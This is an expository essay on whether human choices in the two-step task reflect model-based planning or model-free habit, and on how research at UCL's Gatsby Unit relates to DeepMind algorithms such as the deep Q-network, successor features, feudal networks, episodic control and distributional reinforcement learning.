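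Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, concluded that people given good instructions make mainly model-based choices. They also used simulations to show that a pure planner with a mistaken idea of the task can look like a mixture of model-based and model-free systems. For example, a planner who takes a rare transition as a sign that the odds have changed will repeat the choice that led to the reward, as a model-free learner would. Conversely, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, had shown that small changes to the design can make a purely model-free learner produce the pattern usually taken as evidence of planning.

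Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the experiment with the improved instructions. These strengthened planning, but the direct effect of reward remained. That effect grew when conditions favoured a firm link between stimulus and response, as when an option always stayed in the same place and needed the same key. Misunderstanding the odds would not obviously cause this increase.

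In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (2022), Castro-Rodrigues, Akam, Dayan and colleagues instead explained nothing about the task's structure at first. In their simplified version, 67 healthy volunteers chose between two circles on a screen, each of which led to one side 80% of the time. In the first session of 300 trials, reward strongly increased the tendency to repeat a choice, and there was no significant sign of planning. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 were using a model of the task. Planning rose sharply after the experimenters explained the structure.

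Even in the first session, the volunteers pressed the second key faster after a common transition (about 399 milliseconds) than after a rare one (514 milliseconds). They had learned where each first choice usually led, but they did not use this knowledge when making that choice.

These results support Feher da Silva and Hare's view that instructions are important, but not their suggestion that seemingly model-free behaviour is really planning based on mistaken beliefs about the task. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues fitted three models of planning from mistaken beliefs, and all three did worse than the standard models. Models with other mistaken beliefs might do better. In the extreme case, a person may believe that the first circle itself produces the reward. Planning from that belief leads to the same choices as direct reinforcement, so choices alone cannot distinguish the two.

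The same problem affects the evidence for planning. In both the devaluation test and the standard two-step task, the value of rewards changes but the routes to them stay the same. A learner with a successor representation could therefore pass both tests without searching a decision tree when it chooses.

### Is model-free learning the same as habit?

The 2005 theory identifies habits with stored values. If so, a person's model-free score on the two-step task should predict how habitually they behave in a devaluation test, but Gillan and colleagues found in 2015 that it did not. In the same year, Economides and colleagues found that extended training on the two-step task made people more model-based, whereas long training makes rats more habitual. Participants may have needed that training just to understand the task, which would have hidden any growth of habit.

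Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that an action becomes habitual because the animal has repeated it, whether or not reward followed, and that habits involve no values. In a related book chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace this idea to early psychologists such as William James. If habits come from repetition, a person has to practise doing something else to weaken one, whereas if habits are stored values, learning that the action no longer brings reward should be enough.

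*Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2019) reported that the evidence for this proposal came from a computer simulation, not from living creatures. Repetition can explain why overtrained rats keep pressing the lever, since they have already pressed it many times. There is also some sign of this effect in the 2011 two-step data, where people tended to repeat their first choice regardless of reward.

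But repetition alone cannot explain why reward had such a strong effect on uninstructed volunteers from their earliest trials, or why that effect grows when the task favours links between stimulus and response. It also does not explain why rats need dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum to form a habit. Stored values trained by prediction errors offer a ready explanation. Repetition may well add to the effect of reward, but these results make it unlikely to replace reward as an explanation.

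Researchers have also had trouble producing habits in people by overtraining. In 2018, De Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts, with tasks in which long practice should have made people insensitive to devaluation. Hardwick and colleagues replied the next year with an experiment in which people practised responses to symbols and then had to learn new ones. People answered correctly when they had time, but made the old responses by mistake when they had to respond very quickly. Long practice may therefore create habits that people can usually suppress. That would fit the 2005 paper's suggestion that heavier demands on thinking should favour the cache, though failing to suppress an old response is not quite the same as working for an unwanted reward.

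There is better evidence that people can adjust the balance between the strategies. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage task to test whether people learn how much planning their surroundings call for, and concluded that these demands do guide the balance. The result supports some form of arbitration, but people could be weighing the benefits of planning against its effort just as easily as comparing two variances.

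### Models discovered by computer

All these studies compared models that researchers had written by hand, so even the best model could still be wrong in a way nobody had considered. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, instead trained very small neural networks to predict each subject's next choice. A recurrent network carries information from one trial to the next in its units, and these networks had so few units that the researchers could plot how each reward changed a network's preference.

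Networks with one or two units best predicted the choices of rats and mice on a two-stage task. Networks also did better than the standard models on data from 1,961 people, and those with 5 to 20 units did best. Each person provided too few trials to train a separate network from scratch, so the researchers first trained a large network on everyone's data and then trained a small one to imitate it for each person. Some of the gains in accuracy were modest, and the networks had many more parameters than the models they beat. The researchers guarded against overfitting by testing the networks on choices left out of training.

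The networks also revealed a pattern that the standard models did not capture. When a reward followed a rare transition, several animals moved towards indifference between the two actions. Model-free learning predicts a stronger preference for the action just taken, while planning predicts a stronger preference for the other. In a version of the task where the transition odds sometimes reversed, mice that showed the effect more strongly also tended to perform better, so it is unlikely to be noise.

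A second method keeps the models readable from the start. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, had a language model write and revise candidate models as short programs. One of their data sets came from 548 people who each did 200 trials of the two-step task. They scored each model on predictive accuracy, with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower scores were better.

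| Starting point of the search | Score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free learning only | 257.9 | 221.2 |
| Blend of model-free learning and planning | 255.2 | 221.3 |

The best model developed from the blend kept both systems. It added forgetting, a gradual fading of all stored values, and a bias that affected whether people repeated a first choice after it had gone unrewarded. The best model developed from model-free learning had no planning and added only forgetting. Forgetting improved the predictions far more than a second system did, and once the models included it, one system predicted choices as well as two.

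This result does not rule out planning, because the score covers choices at both stages. The two accounts differ mainly in what they predict for first choices after rare transitions, and a model can do well overall while getting those wrong. In the blended models, Kwon and colleagues also found that the weight on planning was somewhat lower in older people and higher in those with higher IQ, which suggests that the weight measures something real. A blend of two strategies still helps explain why people treat rewards differently after common and rare transitions, but it is no longer the best predictor of their choices as a whole.

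## What DeepMind took from this research

The Gatsby Unit's advertisement for doctoral students lists DeepMind among the companies that its alumni founded. DeepMind is the London artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman set up in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Its first famous program learned to play video games using a form of Q-learning. Shared people and algorithms are only weak evidence that DeepMind built on the Unit's theory, because a researcher may leave a laboratory with friends and confidence but no particular method, and engineers may find the same method in an older source.

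### Who worked at the Unit

Hassabis did his doctorate at UCL's Institute of Neurology, where he studied memory and imagination with Eleanor Maguire from 2005 to 2009, according to Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis*. He then held a fellowship jointly at the Unit, MIT and Harvard until 2010, and Dayan hosted him at the Unit. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Hopfield, Hinton and Hassabis* correctly describes him as an alumnus of the Unit, but by his own record he spent only about a year there.

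Legg already had a theory of intelligence when he arrived at the Unit. He had finished his doctorate in Lugano in 2008 under Marcus Hutter, the originator of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent machine. Wood (2009), in *Machine super intelligence*, announced a public talk by Legg, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Unit. Only one of the seven topics in Legg's outline concerned the brain, and it was the question of whether AI builders could learn anything useful from it. Legg (2014), in *From academia to industry*, described the vision of DeepMind's founders as a union of machine learning and systems neuroscience, the study of how circuits in the brain work together. By this later account, neuroscience was part of the plan for the company.

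According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Arthur Guez*, Guez completed his doctorate at the Unit in 2015 under Dayan and David Silver, and worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. His thesis was about planning in a world whose rules the learner does not yet know. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) tackled this problem in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. They used Monte-Carlo tree search, which judges an action by simulating many possible futures after it. For each simulation, their program sampled one possible world from those its experience had not ruled out. In *Bayes-Adaptive Simulation-based Search with Value Function Approximation*, Guez, Heess and colleagues (2014) added learned values to the search.

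AlphaGo also combined tree search with learned values, but this does not show that it came from the Unit's work. Silver, who belonged to UCL's computer science department, had worked on tree search for Go before he supervised Guez. He probably brought the method to the Unit, and Guez took it with him when he left.

The University of Oxford's *People* lists Charles Blundell, now a research director at Google DeepMind, among the former doctoral students of Yee Whye Teh, who taught at the Unit before moving to Oxford. Teh's field is Bayesian statistics rather than dopamine. The Unit trained people in both machine learning and neuroscience, so a list of its graduates at DeepMind cannot show which subject the company benefited from.

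### Q-learning and the Atari games

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a neural network to play seven Atari video games using only the screen pixels and changes in the score. Their deep Q-network beat earlier learning programs on six games and an expert human player on three. It averaged 168 points to the human's 31 at Breakout, but 1,705 to the human's 28,010 at Seaquest, which requires a longer-term strategy.

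The learning rule is Q-learning, and Mnih and colleagues cited Watkins and Dayan's 1992 proof that it converges. The proof does not cover their program because it assumes a table of values, and no table could hold a separate entry for every possible screen. The program instead uses a network to estimate the value of every action from the last four frames it has processed. Correcting one estimate alters many others, and earlier researchers had shown that this can make the errors grow without limit. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that their method was not guaranteed to converge, though it remained stable in all their experiments.

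They credited much of this stability to a replay memory. The program stored its most recent million frames of experience and learned from batches of 32 steps drawn at random. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a program that learns from them in order trains on only one kind of situation for long stretches. If it favours moving left, for example, it will mostly collect experience of the left side of the screen. Drawing at random from stored experience breaks up these runs and lets the program learn from each experience many times.

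DeepMind's 2015 version added a target network. In the 2013 design, one network produced both the current estimate and the target used to correct it, so a correction that raised the estimate could also raise the target. The 2015 program calculated its targets from an older copy of the network, which it replaced only every 10,000 updates. With the same settings throughout, it learned 49 games and reached a level comparable to that of a professional games tester.

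Between 2013 and 2015, the credit given to neuroscience changed more than the design did. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues traced replay to Long-Ji Lin's 1993 work on robots, justified it on statistical grounds and cited no neuroscience paper. In 2015 a larger team, now including Hassabis and Legg, cited the 1997 dopamine paper at the start, as well as research on how the hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, reactivates recent experience. They thanked Hinton, Dayan and the computer scientist Michael Bowling for discussions. Since replay was already in the 2013 program, the later citations are poor evidence that the idea came from neuroscience. The lack of neuroscience citations in 2013 does not prove that it came from elsewhere, because conversations rarely appear in reference lists.

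DeepMind's next improvement also came from engineering. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) replaced random draws with more frequent replay of experiences that had produced large TD errors, because there is more to learn from them. The change improved the deep Q-network's results on 41 of the 49 games.

### Algorithms with a clearer debt to Dayan

Successor features have a more direct line of descent. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, presented them as a generalisation of Dayan's successor representation. Where Dayan's scheme counts visits to states, theirs adds up the expected amounts of a set of features, such as food and water, and a neural network can estimate these amounts even if no state ever recurs exactly. The value of an action is

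Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Here ψ lists the discounted amounts of each feature that the learner expects after taking the action and then following a given policy, and w lists what each feature is currently worth. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Barreto and colleagues also reduced a weakness of the original, which gives values only for continuing with an old policy. Their learner keeps a separate ψ for each policy it has learned and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Suppose it has one policy for finding food and another for finding water. Going left and then following the food policy should bring 8 units of food and 1 of water, while going right and then following the water policy should bring 2 of food and 6 of water. If a unit of food is now worth 1 and a unit of water 2, left is worth 10 and right 14. As long as the other options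 are worse, the learner goes right without further training.

They proved that if every value estimate is within ε of the truth, this way of choosing falls short of the best old policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 when ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The guarantee covers changes in rewards but assumes that the routes between states stay the same.

Another line of research began in 1993, when Dayan and Hinton, both future directors of the Unit, proposed feudal reinforcement learning. They divided a learner into levels. A manager at each level sets tasks for the level below and rewards it for carrying them out. The lower level can carry out a task without information about why it matters. According to *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), their system learned its test problem much faster than standard Q-learning.

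Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a two-level version at DeepMind and named Dayan and Hinton as their inspiration. The upper network, the Manager, chooses a direction in which the situation should change over the next ten steps. The lower network, the Worker, chooses the actual moves. The Worker receives a bonus equal to the cosine of the angle between the Manager's direction and the direction in which the situation moved. The bonus is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a sideways move and −1 for a move in the opposite direction. The Worker also receives the game's own rewards, unlike the lower levels in the 1993 design.

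The program did much better than a standard network on tasks with long delays between action and reward, including the notoriously hard game Montezuma's Revenge. When Vezhnevets and colleagues tested variants of the design, they found that setting goals as directions instead of fixed destinations and using a new rule to train the Manager were both crucial for the best performance. They had added both features to the division of labour they took from Dayan and Hinton.

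The 2007 theory of episodic control grew directly out of the Unit's work on habit and planning. Máté Lengyel and Dayan argued that an animal new to a place has too little experience to rely on either stored values or a plan. It may do better to remember one occasion that went well and repeat what it did. They proposed that the hippocampus is responsible for this third kind of control.

Blundell and colleagues at DeepMind turned a similar idea into a program in *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016). As *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) explains, the program keeps a table of the highest total reward that has ever followed each action in each state. If an action brings totals of 3, 10 and 4 on three attempts, the table holds 10 from the second attempt onwards. A running estimate that starts at 0 and moves halfway to each new total would go to 1.5,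 5.75 and then 4.875. The program can therefore exploit a success at once, and it learned from much less experience than other deep reinforcement learning programs of the time. However, because the table never lowers an entry, the program will keep overvaluing an action that succeeded once by luck, such as buying a lottery ticket that happened to win.

The best documented link is between Lengyel and Dayan's 2007 theory and the 2016 program by Blundell and colleagues. Blundell and colleagues cited that theory and the 2005 paper on habit and planning, and thanked Dayan and Legg for discussions. But their program relied on memory throughout, which left out a central part of the Unit's account. Lengyel and Dayan expected memory to guide only early choices, with other systems taking over later.

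### Would the engineers have got there anyway?

Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick argued for the value of neuroscience to AI in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They traced reinforcement learning to research on animal learning and compared the deep Q-network's replay memory to a very primitive hippocampus. They also argued that neuroscience can inspire new algorithms and validate existing ones, since finding a known algorithm in the brain is a reason to believe that it could form part of a general intelligence.

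The dopamine finding fits the second description much better than the first. TD learning and Q-learning were both years old before anyone matched TD errors to the activity of dopamine neurons. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had already used TD learning to train a neural network that played backgammon as well as the best humans, and Mnih and colleagues started from his program. The engineering would have worked the same way if dopamine had signaled something else. The finding may still have encouraged Hassabis and Legg to base a company on reinforcement learning when few others would have, but no citation can establish that.

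The Unit also contributed to AI through work unrelated to dopamine. Sham Kakade, who had worked with Dayan on dopamine and novelty, published *A Natural Policy Gradient* in 2001. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself in small steps, each in the direction that most increases average reward. Kakade was concerned that the size of these steps depends on how the programmer happens to describe the policy.

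For example, suppose a learner chooses between two actions, one that earns 1 and one that earns 0. A parameter θ sets the probability of the better action, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and the ordinary gradient is p(1 − p). If the learner picks the better action half the time, the gradient is 0.25. If it does so only 1% of the time, the gradient is 0.0099, so it learns about 25 times more slowly even though it has more to learn. Kakade divided the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in θ alters the probabilities of the actions. Here the Fisher information is also p(1 − p), so the corrected gradient is 1 in both cases. He took the correction from the statistician Shun-ichi Amari, who had developed it for other kinds of learning.

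In 2002 Kakade and John Langford proved that a learner can guarantee improvement by changing its policy cautiously. John Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley drew on both results for trust region policy optimization (2015), which limits how much the policy can change at each update. Schulman's proximal policy optimization (2017), developed at OpenAI, simplified that limit. OpenAI later used the algorithm to train language models from human feedback. This line of work has arguably had more practical effect on AI than successor features, feudal networks and episodic control combined.

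### From DeepMind back to the brain

Ideas have also passed from DeepMind to dopamine research, and this influence is better documented. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind improved the deep Q-network with distributional reinforcement learning. Their program learned the probability of each reward that might follow an action, whereas ordinary Q-learning learns only the average reward.

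A group of simple learners can do something similar if some learn more from rewards that are better than predicted and others learn more from rewards that are worse. Suppose that a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Each learner corrects its prediction at one rate after positive errors and at another after negative ones, and the prediction settles where the upward and downward corrections balance on average.

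| Rate of learning from positive and negative errors | Prediction it settles on | Error if a reward of 6 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Equal | 5 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

If the cue always led to a reward of 5, all three learners would settle on 5. The spread of their predictions therefore gives information about risk that the average does not. When rewards vary, a reward of 6 is less than the optimistic learner predicts but more than the other two predict.

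Dabney and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in a few dozen dopamine neurons that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had recorded in mice. In one task, the mice received drops of seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, without knowing which size would come. The neurons switched from a pause to a burst at different drop sizes, whereas they would all have switched at about the same size if they had shared one prediction. In another task, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Some neurons responded to the 50% odour almost as they did to the 90% one, and others almost as they did to the 10% one.

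Neurons could differ in this way simply because some are more excitable. But the theory also predicts that neurons which respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones should need a larger reward to switch from reduced to increased firing. Dabney and colleagues found this relationship and reconstructed the approximate distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses. The recordings could not show whether the mice's brains used that information.

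Later experiments gave a partial answer. In 2024 Timothy Muller and colleagues, including Dayan, reported optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. In 2025 Adam Lowet and colleagues in Uchida's laboratory found that neurons in the mouse striatum represent how variable a reward is as well as its average. When they destroyed the dopamine fibres that reach this area, the representation of variability became disorganised but the representation of the average survived. This is stronger evidence than the original recordings because it links dopamine to the representation of variability, which the standard theory does not predict.

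In a second DeepMind theory, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues proposed that dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex over many related tasks, until the activity of the network becomes a fast learning system. They trained a recurrent network by model-free methods, froze its connections and gave it the two-step task. It still adapted from trial to trial, and its choices looked model-based. The theory could therefore explain how stored values give rise to planning and why the 2011 brain scans showed mixed error signals. In 2023 Ryoma Hattori and colleagues tested a version of it in mice. Blocking changes in the connections of the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, stopped mice from improving their learning strategy across sessions, but did not stop expert mice from learning within a session.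 Botvinick, the senior researcher on Wang's paper, had joined DeepMind from Princeton in 2016. The Simons Foundation's *Matthew Botvinick* lists him as an honorary professor at the Gatsby Unit.

In 2025, DeepMind continued to use AI to study animals. Pablo Samuel Castro, Kevin Miller (who had earlier proposed the theory of habits without values) and colleagues had a language model write and revise short programs to predict the choices of people, rats and fruit flies. These programs outperformed the best models that researchers had written by hand. Other DeepMind researchers helped the Janelia research campus in Virginia build a simulated fruit fly that learned to walk and fly by reinforcement learning. By then, the company was also using computers to search for its own learning rules. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues reported in a 2025 *Nature* paper that a rule discovered this way outperformed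 all existing rules on the Atari games.
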